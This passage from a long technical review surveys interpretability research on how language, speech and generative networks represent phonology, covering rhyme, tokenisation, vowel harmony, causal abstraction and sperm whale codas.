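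The head isn't essential either. Two other heads, both in layer 14, attend to the same words, and the model could still rhyme as long as any one of the three was working. With all three switched off, it could no longer write a rhyme as a single token. For "plush" it might instead write "l" and then "ush", so it seems to fall back on spelling.

Researchers have found similar mechanisms in other models. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), two attention heads in Gemma2 9B carry information about the rhyme from the end of one line of verse to the next, and changing only those two has much the same effect as changing the rhyme directly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) switched off the features for a couplet's original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The models then produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they rhyme in general. These experiments show that models use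 information about rhyme, but a model could do this with a separate list of words for each rhyme, without anything like phonological features.

### Why is /a/ in the wrong place?

To see how the sounds relate to one another, McLaughlin and colleagues compared the probe's phoneme vectors with the standard chart of vowels by tongue height and backness. They reduced the vectors from 2,048 dimensions to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They fitted PCA to the layer-12 head's outputs for 5,742 words, then projected the phoneme vectors onto the directions it found.

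The result partly follows the chart. Front vowels are at one end, back vowels at the other, and central vowels in between. Within each group, the vowels mostly run in order from close (tongue high) to open (tongue low). But some vowels are out of place. The clearest case is /a/, an open front vowel that appears at the close end of the front vowels. /ɪ/, the vowel of "bit", is further towards the front than it should be. Among consonants, another component consistently separates voiced sounds from their voiceless partners.

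The researchers interpret the departures as the model's own vowel system and draw a new chart to fit them. Some support for this interpretation doesn't depend on PCA. When the researchers replaced the /o/ of "store" with /ɛ/ at low strength, the model produced words with /i/, and it did the same for other words containing /o/. On the standard chart, /i/ does not lie between /o/ and /ɛ/, so the model may arrange these vowels differently. Alternatively, a weak edit may produce a vector unlike any real word's, which the model then handles unpredictably.

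The projection might also have distorted the vowels' relative positions. It keeps two of 2,048 dimensions, selected by PCA for how much the head's outputs vary along them, and that variation may reflect consonants or spelling as much as vowels. The researchers report that the head's outputs for 2,000 words cluster around the matching phoneme vectors in the same plot, but this cannot rule out distortion because both sets of vectors went through the same projection.

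A third possibility is that the chart is the wrong comparison. McLaughlin and colleagues mention in a footnote that the misplaced vowels often occur in English diphthongs. In many transcriptions of English, the symbol /a/ hardly ever occurs outside the diphthongs of "my" (/aɪ/) and "now" (/aʊ/). The chart shows where the tongue is during a steady [a], but a vector for English /a/ would mostly reflect words like "my", whose vowel ends close to [ɪ]. That could explain why /a/ is near the close front vowels. The mismatch would then come from splitting the vowel of "my" into two phonemes, a choice on which linguists disagree.

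Two further experiments would separate these readings:

| Experiment | The model arranges vowels differently | The projection distorts them | The chart is the wrong comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the distances between vowels in all 2,048 dimensions | /a/ is still near the close front vowels | /a/ is near the open vowels | /a/ is still near the close front vowels |
| Treat each diphthong as one phoneme, retrain the probe and repeat the projection | Vowels are still out of place | Vowels are still out of place | The remaining vowels fit the chart |

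If the odd layout survived both experiments, researchers would still need to find out where it came from. Spelling is an obvious candidate, since the letter i stands for /aɪ/ in "mine" and for /ɪ/ in "mint". A layout based on letters should separate the /ɪ/ of "mint" from the /ɪ/ of "busy" and "women", whereas a layout based on sound should keep them together. Testing the new chart on another model would also help, because the researchers drew it to fit this one.

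### What tokens hide

A model that receives "boy" as a single token isn't given its letters or sounds. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained linear probes on six models to decide whether two words rhyme, predict a word's phonemes, and count its syllables. For the rhyme task they used 200 rhyming and 200 non-rhyming pairs, and the words in each rhyming pair had to differ in their last three letters, as "night" and "kite" do. They then repeated the rhyme task with slashes between the letters (b/o/y), which gives the model each letter separately.

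The table gives each model's score at the best of six layers. R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for.

| Model | Rhyme | Rhyme, with slashes | Phonemes (R²) | Syllable count (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.0% | 79.5% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | 66.2% | 79.1% | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| GPT-neo-2.7B | 72.4% | 83.9% | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 82.7% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Llama3-8B | 80.7% | 85.4% | 0.26 | 0.66 |
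| Llama3.1-8B | 79.8% | 85.1% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Random vectors | about 50% | – | about 0 | about 0 |

Slashes helped every model, and the smaller ones most. ByT5-small, which has 300 million parameters and reads text byte by byte, reached 80.1% without slashes, about the same as models more than twenty times its size. So some of the apparent gap in models' knowledge of sound comes from a lack of access to letters. But slashes did not reliably help when Liao and Shi asked models outright whether words rhyme. The probe found information that the models did not use in their answers.

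The method partly explains the low scores for phonemes. Liao and Shi numbered the phonemes from 1 to 39 and had the probe predict the numbers. If phonemes 10 and 20 fit equally well, the probe will predict 15, which is an unrelated sound. They acknowledge that the task suits another kind of probe better, but they wanted a simple one that could not learn much phonology by itself.

Liao and Shi also asked whether it matters where a tokeniser cuts a word. They compare the cuts with the syllable boundaries and count the gaps between letters where the two disagree:

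distance = gaps that disagree / all gaps between letters

"Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal. If a tokeniser splits it into mus-ical, the two divisions disagree at three of the six gaps between letters, so the distance is 0.5. Most models did better on words with a distance of 0 than on words with a distance above 0.25. In Llama3.1-8B, the best R² for phonemes was 0.39 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. For syllable counts, it was 0.94 for the first group and 0.79 for the second.

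The syllable-count result is weaker than it looks. If the cuts fall exactly on the syllable boundaries, a word has as many tokens as syllables, so the probe only has to count tokens. BERT's scores suggest that it does. BERT's input vectors include each token's position in the text, and a probe on the input layer reached an R² of 0.999 for these words before the model had processed anything. The small difference for phonemes is better evidence that the cuts matter, though Liao and Shi note that most of their analyses are correlational. For example, words with badly placed cuts also tend to have more relatives in other languages, and may be harder for that reason.

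Finally, they trained Llama3.1-8B on 4,200 examples, many of which included phonetic transcriptions. The model improved on all three tasks and lost about one percentage point on each of two general benchmarks. The training is useful, but a match with the phonological description is a weaker check on what the model has learned once that description is part of the training.

### Networks trained on phoneme symbols

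Some researchers avoid both spelling and dictionaries by training small networks on phoneme symbols alone. Such a network might receive /p/ as symbol 17 and /b/ as symbol 4. It can learn which symbols occur next to each other, but it has no access to their sounds or to any feature table.

Most of this work is not recent. In 2015, Dunbar and colleagues found that vectors learned from neighbouring sounds captured the features of English much less well than acoustic or articulatory measurements did. *Sound Analogies with Phoneme Embeddings* (Silfverberg, Mao and Hulden, 2018) reported a more positive result for Finnish, Turkish and Spanish. The researchers used spelling in place of phonemes because it is close to phonemic in these languages, though they adjusted the Spanish. They correlated the similarity of each pair of phoneme vectors with the similarity of the two phonemes' features. The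 best vectors came from a network that had learned to inflect words, with correlations of 0.46 for Finnish, 0.42 for Turkish and 0.34 for Spanish. Shuffled vectors did significantly worse.

They also collected the strongest analogies among the vectors, of the form "p is to b as t is to d", and checked them against the features. Even for the best networks, the fourth sound in the top 15 analogies was wrong by two or three features on average.

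In one apparent error, the Finnish vectors treat t as being to d what p is to v, while the feature table predicts b instead of v. But Finnish words do alternate this way: "katu" (street) becomes "kadun" in the genitive, and "apu" (help) becomes "avun". In the data, /b/ occurs only in loanwords. As Silfverberg and colleagues point out, the vectors arguably describe Finnish better than the table does.

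Mayer and Nelson, in *Phonotactic learning with neural language models* (2020), found a similar case in Cochabamba Quechua, a language of Bolivia. Its speakers pronounce one consonant as [ʁ], a continuous sound made far back in the mouth, but treat it as a stop in the rule for which consonants may occur together in a word. A feature table groups [ʁ] with the continuous sounds, but a network trained to predict the next phoneme gave it a vector closer to those of the stops (average cosine 0.31) than to those of the continuous consonants (−0.20). However, a network restricted to the feature table learned the rule just as well, so grouping [ʁ] with the stops was not necessary for learning it.

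The clearest negative result comes from *Using LSTMs to Assess the Obligatoriness of Phonological Distinctive Features* (Mirea and Bicknell, 2019), which trained 50 networks to predict the next sound in English words. Half started with a vector of features for each sound, and half with random vectors. The networks that started with features did worse on new words, although they should have done better if features help a learner discover which sequences English allows. The average log probability of a new word was −20.98 with features and −20.07 without, so the random start made the words about two and a half times as probable.

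The networks with a random start did not develop clear features of their own either. In the best of them, vowels and stops each grouped together to some extent, but the other classes of consonants did not separate well. Mirea and Bicknell suggest that the information may be spread over several layers, where an analysis of the phoneme vectors would miss it. The two groups of networks predicted equally well which made-up words people find English-like.

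Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues later trained a transformer, GPT-2, on 100 million words of English written as an unbroken stream of phonemes (*From Babble to Words*, 2024). They tested it on pairs of a real word and an altered version, such as "temperature" and "tempfature", and it gave the real word a higher probability in 88% of the pairs.

Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *IPA CHILDES & G2P+*, trained small versions of GPT-2 on speech to and around children in 11 languages, again written as phoneme symbols, and probed them for nine features. To stop the probe from memorising, they trained it on all the phonemes of a language except one and tested it on that one. "Syllabic", which mostly separates vowels from consonants, scored highest in every language. "Consonantal", which makes nearly the same division, also succeeded in all of them. Other features varied by language. Nearly all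 of them reached significance in Mandarin but only two did in Spanish, partly because the Mandarin data have 99 phonemes to test and the Spanish data have 24.

No probe in any language learned "delayed release", which separates stops like the [t] of "tip" from affricates like the first sound of "chip". The two differ in how the speaker releases the closure. Goriely and Buttery find the failure unsurprising because their models receive no information about timing. When they arranged the phonemes in a tree by similarity, vowels and consonants separated almost completely in French and Japanese, but the smaller branches often mixed phonemes from different standard classes.

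## Can phonology test claims about rules and causes?

Most of the evidence so far concerns single sounds, such as whether a network represents [b] as voiced or where it places a vowel. Phonologists also describe processes, in which a sound changes depending on its surroundings. In resynthesis with feature directions and the vowel swaps in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, researchers changed one property and checked the sound or word that carried it. A process connects two sounds, so a researcher can change the sound that triggers it and check whether the other sound changes accordingly.

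### A rule and its predictions

Turkish suffixes change their vowel to suit the word they attach to. The plural suffix is -lar in "dallar" (branches) but -ler in "yerler" (places). This is an example of vowel harmony. The vowels a, o and u are back, e and i are front, and the suffix takes its value from the last vowel of the stem. In the notation of *The Sound Pattern of English*, the rule looks roughly like this:

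V → [α back] / V[α back] C₀ __

The part before the slash gives the change, and the part after it gives the context, with a blank where the changing vowel stands. C₀ means any number of consonants, and α stands for either + or −, with the same value in both places. Under this rule, a vowel has the same backness as the vowel before it, however many consonants come between them.

Another Turkish rule turns the d of a suffix into t after a voiceless sound. The suffix for "at" or "in" obeys both rules and so has four forms:

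| | Stem ends in a voiced sound | Stem ends in a voiceless sound |
|---|---|---|
| Last vowel is front | ev-de "at home" | sepet-te "in the basket" |
| Last vowel is back | okul-da "at school" | park-ta "at the park" |

Because the rules are separate, each should affect only its own part of the suffix. If a researcher could make a network treat the vowel of "ev" as back and change nothing else, the suffix should become -da. If it became -ta, the change must have affected voicing as well.

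### Swapping values

Causal abstraction is a method for testing predictions of this kind inside a network. The researcher writes down a hypothetical algorithm with named variables, picks the part of the network that supposedly holds one variable, and replaces that part's value with its value from another input. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then the third. The intermediate sum is 3 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the inputs 4, 5, 6. If some neuron holds this sum, copying its value from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3 should change the output from 6 to 12.

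In Turkish, "in the house" is "evde" and "in the park" is "parkta". A researcher could run a language model on "ev" and on "park", then copy the part of the model's internal state thought to encode "the last vowel is back" from "park" into "ev". The model should then write "evda". If it writes "evta", the copied part also encodes whether the last consonant is voiced. If it still writes "evde", either the information about the vowel is stored somewhere else or the model doesn't use it.

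Networks rarely keep a variable in a dedicated neuron, so researchers train a function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the network's vector in new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which set out the method for neural networks, already recommended linguistics and cognitive science as sources of candidate algorithms.

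### When almost any algorithm fits

Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same vector at any layer, and that at every layer, each possible output has some vector that leads to it.

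In the Turkish example, if every word produces a different vector, a complicated enough map can identify the word "ev" from its vector and set one of the map's output coordinates to "front". After the swap, the map can return any vector that makes the rest of the network write -da. The map alone then computes vowel harmony, and the network need not represent backness in any recognisable way.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using Pythia models and the kind of sentence that Makelov and colleagues used, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The hypothetical algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the swaps worked perfectly even in models with random weights, and they largely worked in fully trained models too small to learn the task. In the largest model they tested, which began to learn the task after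 about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

Conclusions about where the variables were located also depended on the type of map. In a small network that compared pairs of items, linear maps made the variables look much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

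The proof guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that it would work for new inputs. In the small network, even the non-linear map scored only about 50% for one algorithm, probably because the map was too small. Running the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, as Chrupała and colleagues recommended for probes, would help show whether the map is computing the algorithm itself instead of finding it in the network.

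Using only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, which is sometimes false. In the word-repeating network of Momeni and colleagues, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position mostly failed, while edits based on the "spiral" formula worked well. The spiral formula isn't linear in position, but it has only 896 adjustable numbers, fewer than the 1,024 in the less successful "onion" formula. Adding the spiral's rotation to the onion formula lowered accuracy slightly, from 65% to 62%, so the spiral's advantage doesn't come from extra flexibility. Researchers can therefore use nonlinear maps fairly safely if they specify the alternative in advance.

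### Two Turkish predictions, corrected

Salhan and Voudouris propose taking the restriction from linguistic theory. Their position paper contains proposals and illustrations but no experimental results. On their poster, they recommend that researchers admit only alignment maps consistent with known linguistic rules, and treat those rules as hypotheses about what causes what in the network. They would then test whether a component is necessary and sufficient for the predicted effect, and measure how localised it is.

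One Turkish example that researchers have proposed is nasal assimilation, in which [n] moves to the place of the following consonant and so becomes [ŋ] before [g]. They contrast /sen+de/, pronounced [sende], a real word meaning "on you", with /sen+ge/, pronounced [seŋge], whose suffix -ge seems to be made up for the example. They predict that switching off the network's feature for assimilation would produce [senge] and that stimulating it would produce [seŋde]. The first prediction follows from the rule, but the second does not, because speakers make [n] and [d] at the same place and extra assimilation would change nothing. To get [seŋde], the researcher would have to make the network treat the next consonant as velar.

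The harmony example is /kitap+da/, "in the book", pronounced [kitapta]. The d becomes t after a voiceless p, which is the other Turkish rule. The suffix vowel is a in both forms, so the example can't show harmony. The poster also classes the example as opacity, where other changes hide a rule's trigger or its effect, but the p that triggers the t is still pronounced. The predicted change is "Nothing" both for switching the feature off and for stimulating it. Salhan and Voudouris add that if the network doesn't represent harmony causally, stimulating the feature will change nothing in the hidden states. But an intervention changes a hidden state by definition, so the evidence has to come from the output.

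Their idea survives these corrections. The rules do make testable predictions:

| Normal form | Change made inside the network | Predicted form |
|---|---|---|
| [evde] | The last vowel of the stem becomes back | [evda] |
| [kitapta] | The last vowel of the stem becomes front | [kitapte] |
| [kitapta] | The last consonant of the stem becomes voiced | [kitapda] |
| [seŋge] (invented) | The next consonant counts as coronal | [senge] |

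Linguistic theory alone does not solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised, because it restricts the algorithm, while their result concerns the map. A map that performs vowel harmony by itself would be consistent with Turkish grammar. Phonology is more useful as a source of further tests. Harmony applies to most Turkish suffixes, so a researcher could fit the map on the suffix meaning "at" with a few dozen stems, then test it on the plural with other stems. There would be no reason to expect success from a map that had only memorised which stems take -de.

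### A harmony test in a language model

Kim and Lee ran an experiment very close to the corrected harmony prediction. They extended their study of "a" and "an" to four other languages, including Turkish. They used Wikipedia to find tokens that nearly always come before -de or -te and tokens that nearly always come before -da or -ta, then computed the direction separating the two groups in the embeddings of an eight-billion-parameter Turkish model. They then made up new tokens and had the model translate "I work at the ___ every day". As they moved a made-up token along this direction, the model's preferred suffix shifted from the front forms to the back forms.

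A single linear direction therefore controls the choice of suffix, even for words the model has never seen. But Kim and Lee counted -de and -te as one category and -da and -ta as another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the consonant stayed the same, as the rules require. As with "a" and "an", the direction might represent "takes -da" rather than "has a back vowel". Testing whether the same direction turns -ler into -lar would distinguish these possibilities.

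English poses another difficulty because "a" and "an" come before the word that determines the choice. Kim and Lee found that the model's state just before the article already contains a forecast of the next word. In late layers, the right word was among the five best guesses about 90% of the time, though they used only sentences where the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly. They then reused the vowel direction at this earlier point, changing the state along it. At the best layer, this switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases in the three smaller models and 86% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models evidently choose an article using a forecast of the next word's first sound, or of something closely tied to it.

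### Networks that generate speech

Interventions are especially simple in Beguš's generative adversarial networks. The generator receives 100 random numbers between −1 and 1 and turns them into about a second of audio. It has no access to the recordings it imitates, so all variation in its output comes from those 100 numbers, which a researcher can set at will.

To teach the network English aspiration, he cut 5,463 short sequences out of TIMIT. In 4,930 of them, a word starts with p, t or k followed by a vowel, and in the other 533 an s comes before the p, t or k. The delay between the release of the p, t or k and the start of voicing averages 50 milliseconds without the s and 19 with it. After training, he measured this delay in 156 generated sequences with an s and 158 without. It was clearly shorter after s, but the average difference had shrunk from 32 milliseconds in the training data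 to 23.

In 19 of the 156 sequences with [s], or 12%, the delay was longer than in any training example of that type. This probably undercounts the errors. The longest delay after s in the training data was 65 milliseconds, for a t, while no p exceeded 49. A generated [p] with a delay of 60 milliseconds would break the pattern but not be counted among the 19. More training might have removed some of the errors, though. Beguš chose a fairly early stage of training so that he could compare the network with children, who also sometimes aspirate stops after s.

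He then labelled the outputs by whether they contained an [s] and used regression to find which inputs predicted it. Seven of the 100 stood out, though with no sharp boundary between them and the rest. Gradually changing one of these inputs made the hiss of the [s] fade or grow, and values well outside the training range, such as 4.5, made it louder still. Some inputs had to control [s], since the generator receives nothing else, but it is informative that so few have most of the influence. However, these seven inputs control the trigger of the aspiration rule, so they don't show how the network shortens the delay after an [s].

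Beguš's study of local and non-local patterns used 118 pairs of made-up words, each pair giving a word with and without a prefix. The prefix obeys a harmony rule much like the Turkish one, except that its vowel depends on the vowel after it, so [linɔ] becomes [ɛnlinɔ] and [luru] becomes [ɔnluru]. The words also follow local rules, such as one that turns [b] into [pʰ] after a nasal. The network learned the local rules more easily than harmony, as did people who learned the same words.

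This time a single input controlled whether the word had a prefix. Beguš suggests that it took one input instead of seven because the recordings varied less than those in TIMIT. By changing that input, he could add the prefix to a word, along with the accompanying sound changes. He concludes that the network represents a rule as an interaction between inputs, for instance between the one for the prefix and those that shape the rest of the word. This fits the results, but the prefix input is only part of the explanation, because it can't determine which vowel the prefix takes under harmony.

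Rules also apply to sounds, not whole words, so a network that stored each word as a block couldn't have them. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, examined a related network that had learned nine English words, each with its own input code. By editing the output of the first layer, they could make the network produce a single sound in isolation. The codes for different words also shared structure where the words had sounds in common. These results show that such a network can reuse sounds, but nine words are too few to show how far the reuse extends.

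### Twenty-nine processes

Beguš tested a handful of patterns in detail, while Muradoğlu and Hulden (2023), in *Do transformer models do phonology like a linguist?*, tested 29 by looking only at the model's outputs. They invented a language and trained a transformer on its written words, each tagged with the process to apply. For example, given "refend" and the tag DEVOICE, it should output "refent". On new examples, the transformer got between 95% and 100% right for every process.

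A learner could reach such scores with a separate instruction for each sound (b becomes p, d becomes t, and so on), whereas a phonologist would write one rule for the whole class. To tell these apart, Muradoğlu and Hulden removed one sound from the training examples of a process, while a related process showed the transformer that the sound belongs to the class:

| Process | Missing case | Related process in training | Correct on the missing case |
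|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a final vowel | u | Deleting an initial vowel | 98% |
| Lengthening a vowel | u | Shortening a vowel | 100% |
| Doubling a consonant | p | Undoubling a consonant | 97% |
| Voicing a stop between vowels | p → b | Devoicing at the end of a word | 78% |
| Voicing a stop between vowels | p → b | Devoicing at the start of a word | 75% |
| Voicing a stop between vowels | p → b | Voicing at the start of a word | 40% |

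To delete, lengthen or double a sound, the transformer only has to distinguish vowels from consonants. To voice a p, it has to have learned that b is to p as d is to t. A rule that changes the value of "voice" from − to + would cover p automatically, but the transformer often left p unchanged. The result in the last row is the strangest, because the training examples there included the change from p to b, though only at the start of words. This version should have been the easiest for a learner with a general representation of voicing.

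Another process, haplology, removes one of two identical neighbouring syllables, so "totoŋ" becomes "toŋ". The transformer extended it to 94% of words with syllable pairs it had not seen in training. But when a word contained two such pairs, it got only one of 91 right. It typically removed only one syllable, turning "fufuejaja" into "fuejaja", whereas the rule as a linguist would normally write it gives "fueja". The training examples never included a word with two pairs, so they didn't rule out a process that applies only once.

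In *Sub-regular inductive biases in a phonological transformer*, Elsner and Black compared how easily transformers learn different artificial rules. The transformers needed fewer examples to learn more local rules, which agrees with the preference for local rules in human languages. But how easily they learned a rule also depended heavily on whether the preceding or the following sound triggered it, which Elsner and Black consider linguistically implausible. So a transformer can learn the right forms in a way quite unlike what phonologists would expect.

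### Ambiguous and altered sounds

English words can begin with tr or sl, but not with tl and hardly ever with sr. When Massaro and Cohen played listeners sounds halfway between [l] and [r], the listeners tended to hear r after t and l after s. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* repeats this experiment on wav2vec 2.0, with an 11-step series from [l] to [r] in two synthetic voices. In a version that transcribes speech, the preference switched from l to r at the fourth step when the sound followed t and at the sixth when it followed s.

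To see where this happens, the researchers compared each ambiguous sound's vector with those for clear [l] and clear [r]. The context began to matter around the fourth of the model's 12 transformer layers. The bias was weaker but still present in a model trained only on unlabelled speech. It was absent from an untrained copy and from a model trained on non-speech sounds, so it comes from learning about speech.

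Changing the preceding consonant caused the shift, but the experiment doesn't identify what inside the model carries the information. It also can't distinguish a rule from familiarity with the two sequences tr and sl. Adding d would help, because d, like t, can come before r but not l at the start of an English word.

Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, examined a rule whose effect a speech recogniser has to undo. English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "clea[m] pan", because they make the [n] at the lips, like the [p] that follows. They played wav2vec 2.0 sentences with this change and others like "clea[m] spoon", where the context doesn't explain the [m]. The model wrote the intended consonant more often when the context explained the change, but still did so in 40% of the other cases. It therefore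 seems to rely partly on which words exist. For "we[p] pants", it wrote "wept" instead of "wet".

Familiar word pairs explain only part of the effect. The model recovered "mad brother" from "ma[b] brother", although that pair never occurs in its transcribed training data. It left "grea[k] match" uncorrected, although "great match" occurs 43 times in that data. Pouw and colleagues used probes and found that the model's vectors shift from the pronounced sound to the intended one in the last layers. Their interventions suggest that this shift depends on minimal phonological context. This is the closest anyone has come in speech to the nasal-assimilation test that Salhan and Voudouris propose, though it is in English and in the opposite direction.

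### Has anyone found the rule?

A rule as phonologists write it is one statement that covers a whole class of sounds in every word. The experiments support weaker claims to different degrees:

| Study | Does the output follow the pattern? | What controls it? | Evidence for a single general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beguš, aspiration | Mostly, with at least 12% errors | Seven inputs control the [s] that triggers it | None |
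| Beguš, prefixes | Yes, but harmony less easily than local rules | One input controls the prefix | Indirect |
| Muradoğlu and Hulden | Yes, at least 95% | Not tested | Good for vowels as a class, weak for voicing |
| *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* | Yes, as a bias | Context, from about the fourth layer | None, with two contexts |
| Pouw and colleagues | Partly | Minimal phonological context | Some, since unfamiliar word pairs work too |
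| Kim and Lee, Turkish | Yes | One direction in the embeddings | Some, since new words work, but only one suffix tested |

None of these studies has found a rule in that sense. Kim and Lee come closest to finding a variable that a phonologist would recognise, but they state that "rule-like" describes the model's behaviour, not a symbolic rule inside it. *Do transformer models do phonology like a linguist?* contains the best evidence against such a rule, at least for voicing in the transformer studied there.

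### One set of forms, several theories

Researchers can also disagree about which rule to look for. Phoneticians can measure voicing because it is a physical event in the throat, but phonologists have to infer rules from the forms that speakers produce, and different sets of rules can yield the same forms.

Phonologists can disagree even about which forms of a word speakers store. The Turkish word for "book" is "kitap", but with the object ending it becomes "kitabı". One phonologist may assume that speakers store the word with a b and devoice it in "kitap", while another may assume that they store both versions. Wang and Hayes's *Learning phonological underlying representations* treats how far stored forms may differ from spoken ones as a long-standing issue in the field. If an interpretability researcher looked for a stored b in a language model and found none, that would be evidence against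 the first analysis as an account of that model, but not evidence that the model had failed to learn the pattern.

Optimality Theory, a major rival to rewrite rules, compares possible pronunciations against a ranked list of constraints, such as "vowels in a word agree in backness", and selects the best one without a sequence of changes. A network that turned "-da" into "-de" in a separate step would look like a rewrite rule, and one that settled on the whole word at once would look more like Optimality Theory, but both could write perfect Turkish.

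Theories of harmony differ on the role of consonants. In the rule above, backness skips over them. In other theories, as Elsner and Black explain, it spreads through them, so the consonants between two back vowels take on some backness too. A researcher could test this in a speech model trained on Turkish by removing any trace of backness from the consonants and leaving the vowels alone. If the network passes backness through the consonants, it should then predict the suffix vowel less strongly, but if it skips them, its prediction should stay the same. Li and Zhou's small networks computed harmony without an explicit tier for vowels, so a network may do neither.

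## Does success on phonology carry over to domains without a known answer?

If a method finds known phonological features, such as voicing and nasality, in a speech model, researchers may trust it more in domains where the right answer is unknown. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) build this inference into a general scheme for evaluating interpretation methods. They want a method to recover well-understood structure in a controlled setting before anyone relies on it in an open-ended one.

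Sanchez and Yu also say that the controlled setting should be realistic, either as synthetic data or as a simplified version of the actual task. The method should also succeed on at least dozens of varied tasks, so that researchers can state where it applies. Few methods come close to meeting these conditions. Three studies support Sanchez and Yu's own model case, an algorithm that finds interacting factors in biological data, and they think it needs more. Phonology is a single domain, however many languages a researcher tests, and it isn't a simplified version of a task such as finding out whether a language model represents that it is being tested. The inference from phonology to another domain therefore depends on how similar the features in the two domains are.

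### What the inference assumes

One assumption concerns the number of features. PanPhon has 21, while a model of open-ended text may have millions. In a space of a thousand dimensions, 21 features can all have perpendicular directions, but millions cannot, so they interfere with one another. Suppose k features with random directions in d dimensions are active at equal strength. Measuring one of them then also picks up a little of all the others, with a typical total, relative to the strength of one feature, of

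interference ≈ √(k / d)

In SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features and 768 dimensions, this is about 0.21. It would be 0 if the directions were perpendicular. A speech model also represents speakers, words and background noise, so its space holds more features than PanPhon lists. A researcher with only PanPhon can't check how well a method works with those other features.

An SAE for text also has to leave features out. Chanin trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features and assumed they would learn roughly the first 4,096. The SAEs in *AudioSAE* have 6,144 latents, far more than the number of phonological features, so phonology can't test whether a method leaves out the right features.

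Phonological features are also common. TIMIT's five hours of speech contain about 900,000 frames of 20 milliseconds, so if nasals take up a tenth of them, a researcher has 90,000 examples. A text of 900,000 tokens would contain nine examples of a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. But the frequency of phonological features can also make phonology the harder test. An SAE's training favours features that are rarely active, while voicing is present in all vowels and most consonants, so an SAE might split voicing across several features but still find rare concepts in text.

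Phonology therefore can't fully serve as what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call a lower-bound test, where conditions are so favourable that a method that fails has little chance of working on a real language model.

Transfer also assumes that the features in the two domains are similarly abstract. Voicing leaves a trace in the sound wave, and even a network with random weights preserves some of that information, whereas irony has no comparable trace in a text. Success on the more abstract parts of phonology is therefore better evidence for transfer. Finding what the acoustically different d's in /di/ and /du/ have in common, or the class of Turkish stems that take -da, is closer to finding a concept in text.

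Most of these methods assume that a feature is a direction. Choi and colleagues found good evidence for this in WavLM, but Momeni and colleagues' word repeater stores the order of phonemes in a "spiral". A method that looks for directions could work well on WavLM and still miss anything a language model encodes in another way.

### From human speech to sperm whales

One research team has used results on speech to justify applying a method where nobody knows the answer. Sperm whales exchange codas, which are series of clicks lasting less than two seconds. Biologists classify codas by the number and timing of the clicks. In the 1+1+3 type, for example, the first two clicks are further apart than the last three. There is evidence that codas signal identity, but nobody knows what individual codas mean.

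In their August 2026 study of codas, Beguš and colleagues argue that their type of network has already learned words and sound patterns from human speech, "where ground truth is available", so it is reasonable to assume that it will learn meaningful properties of whale communication too.

They trained it on 2,209 codas of the five most common types, all with four or five clicks. As in Beguš's aspiration study, a generator turns 100 numbers into audio, and a second network, the discriminator, compares it with real recordings. Here, though, only 95 of the numbers are random noise. The other five are a code, each set to 0 or 1 during training, and a third network tries to recover the code from the audio alone. The generator is trained to reduce a combined penalty, roughly

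penalty = how easily the discriminator detects the fake + λ × how poorly the third network recovers the code

The generator therefore has to produce believable codas that also reveal the code. Since five bits allow only 32 combinations, Beguš and colleagues expect the generator to use the bits for properties that matter a lot in making a coda convincing.

Within the range of values used in training, the effects of the bits overlap. To separate them, the researchers raised one bit at a time from −1 to 12.5, far beyond that range, and kept the other four at zero. They used the same 2,500 sets of random noise at every value, so only the code differed. They then measured a property of the audio, such as the number of clicks, and computed

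effect of value t = average number of clicks at t − average number at a baseline value

They also computed the average slope, which needs no baseline. As a further check, they trained a separate model to predict the number of clicks from all 100 inputs and looked at which inputs it relied on.

They report that raising bit 1 makes the clicks more numerous, closer together and more regular. The number of clicks and their timing both fit what biologists already thought. Real codas with more clicks also tend to be more regular, and the generator extended this pattern to codas with more than five clicks, which were not in its training data.

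The two other properties were new. Bit 0 controls the average frequency of the clicks, and bit 3 controls how much that frequency varies from one click to the next within a coda. A 2023 preprint by Beguš and colleagues gives the average slopes beyond the training range, with frequencies presumably in hertz:

| Bit | Number of clicks | Average frequency | Variation in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
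| 0 | −0.082 | 128.6 | −10.4 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 11.0 | −10.4 |
| 2 | −0.087 | 4.6 | −30.7 |
| 3 | −0.038 | −8.7 | 21.1 |
| 4 | −0.083 | −15.2 | −21.8 |

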